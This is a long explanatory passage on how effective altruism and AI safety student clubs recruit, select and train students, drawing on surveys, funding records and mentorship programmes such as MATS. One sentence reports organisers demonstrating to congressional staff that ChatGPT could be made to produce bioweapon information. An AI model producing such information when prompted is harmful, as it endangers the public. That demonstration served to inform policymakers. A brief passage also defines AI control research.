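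Another reason for caution is that Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford, whose groups earned the most credit, supplied fewer respondents per undergraduate than MIT and Yale, whose groups earned less. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT and about 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge, but MIT had only some 4,500 undergraduates, compared with about 12,000 at each of the other two. According to Open Philanthropy, an MIT student was about twice as likely as an Oxford or Cambridge student to end up in the survey. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge.

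The numbers are small (7% of 217 is 15 people), and some of these people may have found EA only after graduating. Still, this doesn't fit well with the idea that a strong group is the main reason a university produces recruits. What kind of students a university admits, or whom Open Philanthropy's advisers happened to know there, may matter more. Rose, more hopefully, concluded that groups at places like MIT and Princeton might have room to achieve much more.

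CEA also encouraged this concentration by giving extra support to 19 groups, chosen mainly because their universities had a record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners and politicians. Of the 16 groups it named, all but one (in Hong Kong) were in the United States or Britain. These universities admit many foreign students, so the field can still draw people from other countries. But a talented student in Lagos or São Paulo was much less likely to encounter a well-supported group without first winning a place abroad.

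The concentration at elite universities explains less about what members study. Of Open Philanthropy's respondents, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. Recruiting at Harvard would not by itself produce such a high share, so something about the ideas, the groups or the advisers' choices must have favoured people from these subjects. There is less evidence on class. Elite universities take many of their students from well-off families, and Banerjee said that most of the EA organisers he knew of came from wealthy backgrounds.

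### Students who agreed but had never heard of EA

If the groups found only students who were already sympathetic, a campus-wide survey should show how many such students there were and how many the group had missed. Caviola, Morrissey and Lewis (2022) carried out such a survey at New York University (NYU). Their paper, *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet*, analyses answers from 938 students.

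About 41% of the students surveyed said they had heard of effective altruism (EA), but only 7.4% of the sample could clearly explain it. Everyone then read a one-page introduction. The researchers classed 8.8% as very sympathetic because they agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on both concern with effectiveness and willingness to help people far away from them. Only 14.5% of this group had known what EA was. Scaled up to the whole university, these figures imply about 3,800 very sympathetic students whom EA had not reached.

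Among students who already knew about EA, 17.6% were very sympathetic to it, compared with about 8% of those who didn't. Sympathetic students may have found EA sooner, or learning about it may have made them sympathetic. Surveying each student only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

Students rated the argument that AI might cause human extinction at 3.9 out of 7 for plausibility, just below the midpoint. Of seven career paths, they were most interested in reducing extreme poverty and least interested in AI safety. Those who already knew about EA found the AI argument no more convincing than other students did. This is a weak test, because only about 70 students knew about EA and few of them had taken a fellowship. But even among all 938 students, agreement with EA's basic ideas correlated only weakly (0.15) with finding the AI argument plausible, accounting for about 2% of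 the variation.

Few students at NYU, then, went straight from "do the most good" to "work on AI". If most of a group's committed members end up favouring work on AI, either weeks of reading and conversation persuaded them or the unpersuaded left. This shift could also change the group's makeup. Neither gender nor SAT scores predicted agreement with EA, and most fields of study made no difference, although arts and humanities students agreed slightly less. Interest in working on AI risk was higher among men and among science and engineering students, and lower among humanities students. A group could therefore start with a mixed membership and become more male and more technical as it moved towards AI, even if it treated everyone alike. The correlations with interest in AI risk are modest, however (0.23 for science and engineering students, 0.16 for men).

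Students can also express agreement without acting on it. 63% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities, a figure the researchers called completely implausible. When the researchers offered a newsletter, 27% said they wanted it, but 2.3% clicked the link and at most two people signed up.

One commenter's estimate of how many potential members EA had yet to reach depended on the share of very sympathetic students who would take major action. If the share is 5%, the top 40 English-speaking universities should contain or have recently produced about 8,000 potential members under 30, of whom EA had reached perhaps 1,000. If it is below 1%, EA had already found most of them. A student organiser thought that at most 5% of those who finish an introductory fellowship make a high-impact career change, and that most members drift away. At that rate, a typical fellowship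 group of 15 would produce less than one such change on average, and that student might have made it anyway.

### Yale's interview scores

Yale's group interviewed applicants for its fellowship, scored them from 1 to 5 on several qualities and admitted about 15 each time. After organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in had become extremely involved, McCurdy and Woodside compared fellows' interview scores with their later levels of engagement. They used Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 when two rankings are exactly opposite to 1 when they are identical. They found no detectable relationship in the four cohorts from spring 2019 to summer 2020, with values of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

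Each cohort had at most 17 fellows, so these results could have occurred even if the scores were useful. For autumn 2019, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.69. David Moss, who had analysed the EA Survey, pointed out that the comparison included only people who had scored well enough to get in. Another commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height hardly predicts pay among players even though teams are right to prefer tall people. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the spring terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

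They knew of only about three applicants who became involved after a rejection, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The fellowship may lead people to get involved, or rejection may put them off. The EA group at the London School of Economics, which turned away about 60% of applicants to its first fellowship, found that those it admitted were 35% more likely to take part in its other activities. That difference disappeared once the organisers controlled for application scores. This is similar to comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected, and it suggests that the group admitted people who were already more likely to get involved. However, the comparison included few people and covered only the weeks of the course.

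Yale's interviewers didn't identify the future leaders among their applicants, though they probably would have if those students had arrived obviously better suited to EA than everyone else. Whatever set them apart either didn't show in an interview or developed later, so selection at admission probably doesn't fully explain who became a leader. Yale's organisers decided to stop ranking applicants and to accept everyone above a basic standard if they had room. A commenter warned other groups against admitting only the keenest applicants, because those students would probably have become involved without a fellowship.

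### Pressure, retreats and pay

Banerjee mainly complained that the groups rewarded agreement. After the retreat, people approved when he told them he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why. When he later had doubts, he had to justify them. He thought retreats made this worse, because newcomers in an unfamiliar place hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, and they have no time to check them during the retreat. His evidence came from Columbia and from talking to organisers at other selective American universities.

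A student who had helped restart a group elsewhere described an almost identical experience. This student had left because other members would not engage with criticism of AI safety, and was "quite certain" that pretending to prioritise it would bring in money from CEA. Others, by contrast, remembered experienced members thinking less of people who agreed with them for sloppy reasons. Both can happen, since a senior researcher and an excited second-year organiser may react differently to a newcomer who expresses the expected views.

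Jessica McCurdy, who had moved from Yale's group to lead CEA's work with universities, accepted much of the criticism. She said CEA's most common reason for refusing to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. CEA tries to screen for this by raising counterarguments when it interviews organisers. That is a sensible check, but such refusals were frequent enough to show that shallow agreement was common even among students who wanted to teach the material.

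McCurdy defended retreats because they give people time to think about large questions and show them that others have changed their careers. She had often felt out of place at her first few, and was glad to have friends outside EA who could challenge what she had heard. Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops deliberately used an intense setting to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter had accepted the risk there because the staff taught ways of thinking and kept their conclusions about AI out of the workshops. Learning that student retreats promoted a particular cause made the commenter less willing to see the university programmes continue unchanged.

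Banerjee called his pay "an outrageous amount" and doubted that it had made him work any harder. One commenter feared that high pay would attract people who cared more about the money than the mission. Another worry was that organisers who expect more funding for promoting AI safety might come to believe in it sincerely, because people dislike saying things they don't believe. McCurdy said that being paid had allowed her to spend time on her group while she was a student with several part-time jobs.

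### What the Washington Post found at Stanford

The 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News brought these arguments to a much larger audience. Its main source was Paul Edwards, who had taught a first-year class on human extinction at Stanford since 2018 with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. Open Philanthropy had given the two more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, and was surprised that some were more concerned about AI destroying humanity. He thought they were learning from online forums that had become an "alternate universe" without expert review.

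Mukobi's plans for a new AI safety group at Stanford gave this some support. He wrote that, to protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Students would then be least likely to meet, through the group, the professors most likely to find a flaw in the case for AI safety. Mukobi also left EA and longtermism out of his email advertising the group's seminar. A student could find the case for AI safety convincing without either, but might still have liked to know where the group's ideas and money came from.

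Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, told the newspaper that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from harms such as racist algorithms. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that those harms deserved a strong response too, and that the funder had concentrated on more speculative risks because others were neglecting them. Luby found the students' arguments persuasive. Edwards still thought climate change was the greater threat, but after ChatGPT he agreed there should be room for AI safety. He welcomed a new class on alignment, which a postdoctoral fellow would teach as a regular Stanford computer science course.

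The newspaper put Open Philanthropy's spending on a "pipeline of talent" at nearly half a billion dollars. That total also covers think tanks, prizes and research, so student groups received only part of it. The report shows that students had unusual resources and heard one side of the argument more often than the other. It doesn't show how many changed their minds as a result. Mukobi, the student it follows most closely, resisted the idea at first.

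### Funding and numbers since the collapse of FTX

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, EA lost one of its largest donors and much of its good reputation. Funding for student groups continued because Open Philanthropy was already paying for many of them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact*, it gave $405,254 in November 2023, a year after an earlier grant, for a shared office and for EA and AI safety groups at four London universities.

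Student interest fell, though there are few good counts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a February 2024 forum discussion, 291 people completed an introductory fellowship in the Netherlands in 2022 and 212 in 2023. Organisers there also saw students turning from EA in general to AI safety. CEA reported moderate declines across most of its programmes in 2023 and 2024. The FTX scandal probably contributed, but the release of ChatGPT in the same month as FTX's collapse gave students who cared about AI a reason to look for a group devoted to it.

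In December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand the funding of EA groups to CEA and stop paying undergraduate organisers of any group, though it would still cover expenses such as food and retreats. It believed the stipends had real value, but clubs in other fields seldom paid undergraduates, and it didn't want organisers who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness was giving up something cost-effective for the sake of appearances. Another commenter worried about class, because students who have to earn money during term would now find it harder to get experience of running a group, which helps candidates in a competitive job market. Banerjee had suggested paying only those who needed it, which would have addressed both the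 complaint about waste and the one about class.

By then the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had begun supporting ten groups more closely, at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Joris Pijpers reported in *Joris P's quick takes* that groups in this pilot received an average of 32 fellowship applications in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. The Centre's *CEA is growing again* gives the following counts for the next year.

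| Students in groups that CEA supports | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an introductory fellowship, pilot groups | 113 | 235 |
| Completed an introductory fellowship, other groups | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members, pilot groups | 36 | 84 |
| Highly engaged members, other groups | about 200 | about 275 |

The number of students who completed a fellowship rose by roughly a fifth, but most of the growth came from the pilot, whose share of completions rose from about 15% to 25%. If the pilot took in more groups in 2025, that would explain some of the increase. Either way, the recovery has relied heavily on the kind of university that already dominated the 2020 survey.

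In 2026 several groups are trying to reach students before they arrive on campus. *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026) describes online fellowships for incoming first-year students, which Yale tried in 2025. Princeton had over 130 sign-ups for the summer of 2026, and a Yale organiser reported more than 250 applications. For comparison, from 2018 to 2020 Yale interviewed 22 to 40 people for each fellowship. Not everyone who signs up will finish, and EA groups at some other universities have closed.

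Incoming students make good recruits for the organisers because they are eager to make friends and don't yet belong to any club, which gives EA a "first mover's advantage". These students will hear EA's arguments before they meet the professors and classmates who might dispute them. Some will have heard the arguments even earlier, at Non-Trivial or Leaf, where a staff member for both programmes offered to help organisers advertise to alumni.

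## AI safety student groups

From about 2022, students at several universities set up clubs devoted to AI safety alone. Newcomers no longer had to spend weeks on charity and animal welfare, or accept a theory about how to do good, before starting on AI safety. The clubs now have their own funder and support network, so a student who enters the field through one in 2026 may never have attended an effective altruism meeting.

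### How the Harvard and MIT groups began

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in the spring of 2022, after a semester in which students handed out copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners about existential risk. The founders then wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all joined. Three months later, according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), the group had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety.

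This very high rate mostly reflects selection rather than persuasion, because the founders admitted only people who were already considering a career in alignment. They gave the earlier outreach much of the credit for supplying such people.

The founders wanted a club that had a narrower mission than EA's and was open to members with other motives. They presented AI safety as a fascinating research problem as well as a danger, and kept general talk of existential risk to a minimum. Members met over dinner on Mondays and spent about half of each meeting reading research in silence, so everyone had done the reading. The founders also thought that working on a frightening problem was healthier than only talking about it.

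Nyandoro reported in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* that by March 2023 the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship. Its founder, Alexander Davies, had come across the arguments about AI risk while doing machine learning research, so the club can't have caused his concern. His deputy, Max Nadeau, warned that economic or military competition might lead organisations to deploy dangerous models early.

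MIT's group also dates from 2022. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* calls it a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Its home page more mildly describes students who work to reduce risks from advanced AI. The group's eight-week introductory course requires no background in the subject, according to the home page. MIT AI Alignment reports more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on its Slack. To become a member, a student must have taken the course or have similar experience, and must complete an application that takes about an hour. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit, supports both this club and the one at Harvard, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).

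Both clubs publish counts of their members' research. MIT's lists 43 papers by members and alumni, and AISST counted more than 24 papers and governance works from the summer of 2024, many of them led by undergraduates. These counts are better evidence that the clubs have capable researchers than that the clubs trained them, because AISST's members spent that summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere, and other institutions probably supervised much of their work.

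### Georgia Tech's funnel

The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, which a student, Gaurav Sett, founded in 2022, has published more about its recruits than most groups. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), report that its introductory fellowship received over 160 applications in 2024–25. The group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 places. Fewer than 20% of fellows, at most about 25 people, became engaged members.

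More than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship. That figure would be just as high if the fellowship had changed nobody's mind, because the fellowship is the usual way into the group. The 20% figure is more informative because it means that at least four in five people who liked the idea enough to apply and won a place did not get much further.

The following year, the group received 359 applications for its technical and policy fellowships and accepted about 169, according to its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026). The table shows the technical fellowship.

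| Technical fellowship at Georgia Tech | Applied, autumn | Accepted, autumn | Applied, spring | Accepted, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 67 | 18 (27%) | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| Master's students | 34 | 18 (53%) | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| Doctoral students | 20 | 9 (45%) | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Non-students | 29 | 13 (45%) | 3 | 2 (67%) |

In the autumn, when places were scarce, undergraduates were about half as likely as graduate students to get in. In the spring, with fewer applicants, the difference nearly disappeared. The organisers called their selection noisy and regretted losing several strong applicants in the autumn. The 92 people they turned away from the technical fellowship are therefore a useful comparison group, although some may have reapplied, and following them up would take little effort.

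Half the fellows in a typical technical cohort left before it ended, compared with 15% in policy. Yet the group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time roles that year. Their destinations included MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, the American Enterprise Institute and the Georgia House of Representatives. Some of these positions are further training, and the organisers called the year an outlier.

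The group's leaders attribute the result partly to concentrating on a few people. During the fellowship, they look for students who have done something impressive in their own field, think clearly about strategy, change their plans when the evidence changes and reliably finish their work. They recommend these students for research projects, send them to workshops and suggest they become organisers. The leaders also hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. One success story began when Yixiong had dinner with Parv, who became an organiser within about a week and is now METR's chief of staff. Another began with an existing friendship. Students the leaders didn't know or notice would have had less of this help.

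Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative also reports that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. This suggests that the group mostly found committed people and helped them progress faster. Glenn Matlin, for example, was already a doctoral student in computer science when Yixiong and Parv asked to hear about his research, and he told Georgia Tech's news service that the fellowship had helped him apply to MATS.

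The group had much less success with everyone else. About 40 people joined its technical training cohorts, and only two still work with it. The organisers mentored six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. They also encouraged fellowship graduates to propose ideas to outside mentors and offered to introduce them, but none pursued a project. The organisers wondered whether this was a problem, since people eventually have to show initiative to contribute to AI safety. If they are right, the fellowship mainly tests whether participants will take that initiative.

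A small survey at the University of British Columbia measured persuasion more directly. Lucy and Josh, who founded the AI safety group there, asked participants in their introductory course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. They collected 22 anonymous answers after the first session and 16 after the last, and found little difference between the two sets. Even a small increase could have come from doubters leaving the course.

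Josh started the group partly because he expected students who had given their careers little thought to change direction once they heard strong arguments about AI risk. He no longer expects this to happen reliably. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of them. Both results can be true, because an average over 16 people could easily hide one or two large changes.

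### Who pays, and where the next groups will open

Until July 2025, Open Philanthropy funded the organisers of AI safety groups directly. It then gave that role to Kairos, a nonprofit whose programmes include the Pathfinder Fellowship for group organisers and SPAR, which matches newcomers with research mentors. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) tells EA groups to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead, so a student who wants money for a new club has to decide whether it is an AI safety group or an EA group. Kairos doesn't fund every AI safety group, and MIT's names Coefficient Giving as its funder.

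Support has grown quickly. Open Philanthropy granted Kairos $886,285 in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. By the autumn of 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years, but the clubs will receive only part of it because it also has to pay for SPAR, workshops and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when it began.

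Kairos has traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and checked each match by hand, so the count is credible. Kairos believes it was the main reason a large fraction of them took those jobs, partly because many had no contact with other AI safety programmes, but that share is a judgement.

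Kairos also runs Talent Commons, a database through which it and similar organisations can share what they know about participants and job applicants, with their consent. Candidates can see their own profiles and opt out. The database should help employers find able students they would otherwise miss. But it could also give an organiser's early impressions more weight. If a club leader singles out one first-year student and overlooks another, that could affect both students' chances in several later rounds of selection.

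Clubs are also about to open on more campuses. In the 2023 survey, respondents named university groups more often than any other influence, with 25% mentioning one. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With money from Kairos, the initiative looks for students who could start a group, helps them plan and prepares them to apply for Pathfinder.

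Its 36 priority schools are quite different from the four universities whose EA groups received most of the credit in 2020. They include large public universities such as Ohio State and Texas A&M, eleven liberal arts colleges, two historically Black institutions (Howard and Spelman) and two universities with strong religious identities (Notre Dame and Brigham Young). If clubs succeed there, the field could draw on students from a wider range of regions and backgrounds, though most would still come from selective colleges. The list omits at least 27 of the 63 top universities without a group, and the initiative initially covered only the United States.

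The search for founders may also limit the range of outlooks among the new groups. The Seeding Initiative looks for candidates on LinkedIn, Reddit and online communities devoted to AI safety, then uses a first call to screen them for "mission alignment" and knowledge of the subject. This is a reasonable way to choose someone who has to explain AI safety to strangers, but it also means that a new club at Howard or Brigham Young will probably have a founder who has read much the same things as the founders at Harvard.

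New York University is also on the list. Students there ranked AI safety last of seven possible careers in a survey by Caviola and colleagues. Interest in AI has risen since, but a club at NYU would have to persuade more of its members than a club at MIT does, or accept attracting only a small minority of students.

### Whether these recruits differ from those who came through EA

AI safety student groups probably haven't much changed the mix of subjects studied by people entering the field. The route through effective altruism already favoured technical students, and a club that advertises AI safety may attract them from its first meeting.

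But some student groups also run policy programmes. Georgia Tech's received about a third of the group's 359 applications, though many of those applicants were not students. AISST runs a policy fellowship alongside its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes the club's members as "technical, law, and policy students".

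There is less evidence about political views, because Georgia Tech's group records applicants' degrees but not their opinions. Its members have gone on to a conservative think tank and a state legislature, so they don't go only to left-leaning organisations. Its leaders have shown congressional staff how to make ChatGPT produce information about biological weapons, and have argued at a campus conference against releasing the weights of the most advanced models. They now expect AI to become a major election issue and plan more advocacy, which could attract politically active students or put others off.

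The clearest change is in why people join. Kairos says that many applicants cite recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. These people became interested because of what AI systems had already done, whereas a student who followed the EA route in 2018 had to extrapolate from much weaker systems and usually encountered AI risk as the conclusion of an argument about future generations.

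At Georgia Tech, Ishan Khire joined the student group in his first year to find people who cared about AI safety, and Rocio Perales Valdes, now co-director, emphasised how hard it is to govern a technology whose abilities change so fast. Yixiong Hao, the other director, sounded more like an EA organiser, telling the university that markets neglect the risks of AI and that convincing smart people to work on them offers "higher leverage" than anything Hao could do directly. A group can drop EA's name and still keep its way of reasoning, especially among the people who run it.

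The wider appeal also causes friction. In British Columbia, the organisers welcomed students with any concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction. Most members wanted to discuss present harms, and those who cared most about extinction were outnumbered. Lucy and Josh advise other founders who want to focus on catastrophe to start small, establish that focus in the group's culture and only then expand. This would make a club easier to run, but its members would also hold more similar beliefs before the first open meeting, without anyone having changed their mind.

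### A weekend retreat in Massachusetts

The Harvard and MIT clubs bring students from different campuses together at joint retreats. According to Teal's *Workshops and Events Lead*, an advertisement for an organiser, the clubs hold five retreats a year in Essex, Massachusetts, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. They want to hold eight, which would increase the number of places from about 200 to 320 a year and give many future researchers the same introduction to the professional field.

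In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8, a Carnegie Mellon student who attended in March 2026, records the opinions he wrote down on the flight there. He began as a sceptic who thought companies exaggerated the race with China to escape regulation and distrusted AI companies in general. He also believed the world would not end within five years, so students should stay at university and learn the foundations.

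In the first talk, an Anthropic employee asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. Speakers from Redwood Research and METR followed, and only one speaker came from academia. Many talks assumed that AI might automate research within two or three years. On the second day he talked to people from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next morning.

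He came home thinking that there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research very soon, and that working at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong. He still planned to go to graduate school, though several people had questioned how much good he could do there. He also still wanted much stronger regulation, and to his surprise, many of the researchers agreed but seemed to think it unrealistic.

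His account partly supports Dave Banerjee's complaint about EA retreats. Two days of tiring conversation moved a newcomer towards the prevailing view, and he had little chance to check what he heard. But people argued with him instead of just approving when he agreed, and he kept the opinions he had thought about most. He later felt alone for several days and learned that others had felt the same after these workshops. He also admitted that his list of earlier views made him sound more extreme than he was, so his views may have shifted less than he described.

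### Undergraduates or graduate students

Student club organisers who believe AI may soon automate research face a problem, because a first-year student may need several years to become useful and there may be nothing left to do by then. In 2025 Georgia Tech's organisers decided to spend less time training new undergraduates and more on graduate students, professors and university leaders.

Yixiong and Parv estimated that even a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job in industry, while most graduate students only have to redirect their research. Graduate students are also more reliable and more ready to apply for the jobs that organisers suggest. Yixiong and Parv thought undergraduates would soon pick up the skills elsewhere anyway. They made an exception for first-years, who are often undecided about their careers and can help run the club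 for several years if they stay.

A University of Chicago organiser replied in favour of giving beginners their first research experience. The organiser thought this could bring a student about a year closer to a job in AI safety, although getting there would still take three years or more. That is too slow if AI transforms the world in 2027, but the organiser argued for planning as if there are at least five years left, because a student club can achieve much more in that case. The organiser admitted to being biased, because they thought very short timelines much less likely than most other organisers did.

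Georgia Tech's organisers said that nearly all students who volunteer for research already have some experience, and guessed that fewer than 5% have none. They would rather help the best of these students publish a first paper on AI safety, because they believe this shortens the path to a job much more.

Whether a club should recruit first-year or graduate students depends on how long each takes to train, how long human researchers will matter, and how much effort each takes to recruit. Suppose, for illustration, that a first-year needs three years to become useful and a graduate student needs one, and that human researchers are equally likely to matter for two more years or for ten. The first-year can expect to contribute 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 useful years, and the graduate student 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. If a club can recruit two first-years for the effort of recruiting one graduate student,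 it should choose the first-years, who together can expect to contribute 7 useful years.

If the short scenario has a 90% chance, the expected years fall to 0.7 for the beginner and 1.8 for the graduate student, who is then the better choice even if recruiting them takes twice the effort. The Chicago organiser is right that most of a club's expected benefit can come from the longer scenario. In the 50% case, 4.5 of the graduate student's 5 expected years come from it. But the graduate student also does better in that scenario, so the case for beginners depends on whether they are easier to recruit or the club makes more difference to them.

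The Georgia Tech group's intake became more balanced but still included many undergraduates, who made up 42% of applicants across both fellowships in 2025–26 and 41% of those accepted. The larger change was among professors, none of whom the group had found to be actively interested in AI safety in earlier years. By the summer of 2026 its leaders had met about eight more, and at least six professors had agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre, which the dean of computing had approved in principle.

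Verbal promises are easy to make, and Lucy and Josh found professors in British Columbia hard to interest. But whatever the timelines, outreach to professors can make students more likely to hear an expert disagree with them. Gabriel Mukobi had planned to avoid approaching sceptical professors at Stanford, whereas Georgia Tech's group ran a war game about advanced AI for faculty and staff, and senior professors came even though they found its assumptions ridiculous.

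Kairos has moved in the opposite direction from Georgia Tech. When it started in 2024, it estimated that its best participants would take one to three years to have an effect, and it considered shifting away from people early in their careers. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for university groups. By that estimate, an exceptional undergraduate is useful at least as soon as the graduate student in the example above.

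The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows. Kairos may have noticed some of them because they moved fast. For the typical fellow at Georgia Tech or British Columbia, two or three years is still a better guess.

### Leaving university to work on AI risk

Kairos thinks its best participants now move faster mainly because they feel more urgency, and it cites students dropping out of university to work on AI safety as one example. According to the organiser at Chicago, three students there had done so by 2025. The quick results that attract funders to student outreach therefore depend partly on some students giving up or postponing their degrees.

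The best-known case is Alice Blair, who left MIT and now works at the Center for AI Safety. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said, as Landymore reported for Futurism in 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Students can acquire such a fear from a club, from reading or from using AI systems, so a case like hers can't be credited to campus outreach without other evidence.

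Students are also leaving for ordinary AI careers. In November 2026, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, advised promising students to join AI companies before finishing their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Brown said that people hired that way had performed exceptionally well. But the companies had picked those people because they were already exceptional, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen to a typical student who followed the advice. The success stories of AI safety clubs are weak evidence for the same reason.

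A student who leaves university because of a forecast also takes a risk that the club does not share. If powerful AI arrives later than expected, the organisers will still have gained a researcher two years early, but the student may have to compete for jobs without a degree. Students with family money or a firm job offer can take that risk more easily, so a field that rewards leaving early may end up with fewer people from poorer families.

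Clubs also change as members leave. The Chicago organiser thought that the students most determined to have an effect before AI transforms the world tend to drop out of university, and that those who remain should plan for a future at least five years long. Sceptics may also stop attending because they find the arguments weak. A survey of current members would miss both groups, and could make the club look more moderate than the people it has sent into the field.

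## Introductory courses, mentorship and what newcomers choose to research

A student convinced by a club that AI is dangerous still has to decide which part of the problem to work on. Introductory courses affect that choice by introducing thousands of people to the same set of problems. Mentorship programmes narrow it further because they can offer places only on topics that experienced researchers are willing to supervise.

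### From a reading list to a planned course

Many student groups took their syllabus from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that began in Cambridge's EA community. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the 2022 alignment syllabus, and the organisers, who now run their courses as BlueDot Impact, offered places to 342 people. They openly aimed to recruit people to alignment by teaching participants about it, motivating them to work on it and helping them find a way to contribute.

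In 2022 participants received a fixed list of readings, and each discussion plan consisted of a few open-ended questions. The organisers struggled to find enough discussion leaders and often didn't know who had turned up. BlueDot's later courses have a planned narrative, exercises before each session and activities built around set learning objectives. Trained teaching fellows each lead five to ten courses, and BlueDot revises the material using participants' feedback on each reading.

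These changes probably made the course better, but they also made it more uniform. In the earlier format, a group had only a few open questions and could spend the whole session on whether the readings were right. Under the later format, fewer teachers give more people the same account of which problems matter. BlueDot could learn how much this affects participants' research interests by asking them to rank the problems before and after the course.

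The syllabus also became an entry standard. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the alignment course. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should prepare for a job. *Survey results* reports that they recommended BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme, and that several said one course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI for most roles outside technical research.

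The shared syllabus matters less once newcomers have a mentor. In the summer of 2023, MATS asked its fellows to take Alignment 201, a more advanced course. About a quarter attended none of the discussion groups, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told fellows to give the course low priority.

### How MATS fills its places

MATS chooses mentors, who then choose fellows. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for only 80. Twelve advisers from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants out of 10. MATS accepted those who averaged 7 or more and some who scored between 5 and 7, partly to keep the research varied. It called this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisers, advisers pick mentors, mentors pick fellows,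 and fellows often pick the specific project.

How much choice fellows have over their research depends on the mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS lists a cybersecurity benchmarks group that assigns the project's direction and lets fellows decide how to carry it out. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out and state their preferences, though they may also pitch their own. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to propose something new, but those fellows have already applied to work on biosecurity.

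The table shows how MATS fellows' research has divided among three large topics. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out in detail how the model works. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, often to find dangerous abilities. The third topic combines oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people find hard to check, and control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

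| MATS cohort | Fellows | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | about 20% (mechanistic only) | about 33% | not given |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | about 90 | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% | 22% | 31% |

The first row counts final projects, and its interpretability figure covers a narrower category than those in the other rows, so the increase after it may be smaller than it looks. In the last cohort in the table, a further 13% worked on "agency", which covers theories of how ideal agents behave and cooperate, and 10% on governance. Later cohorts are harder to compare because MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including security, biosecurity and founding new organisations, and most of the topics in the table would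 now fall within a single track called Empirical.

### Following one topic

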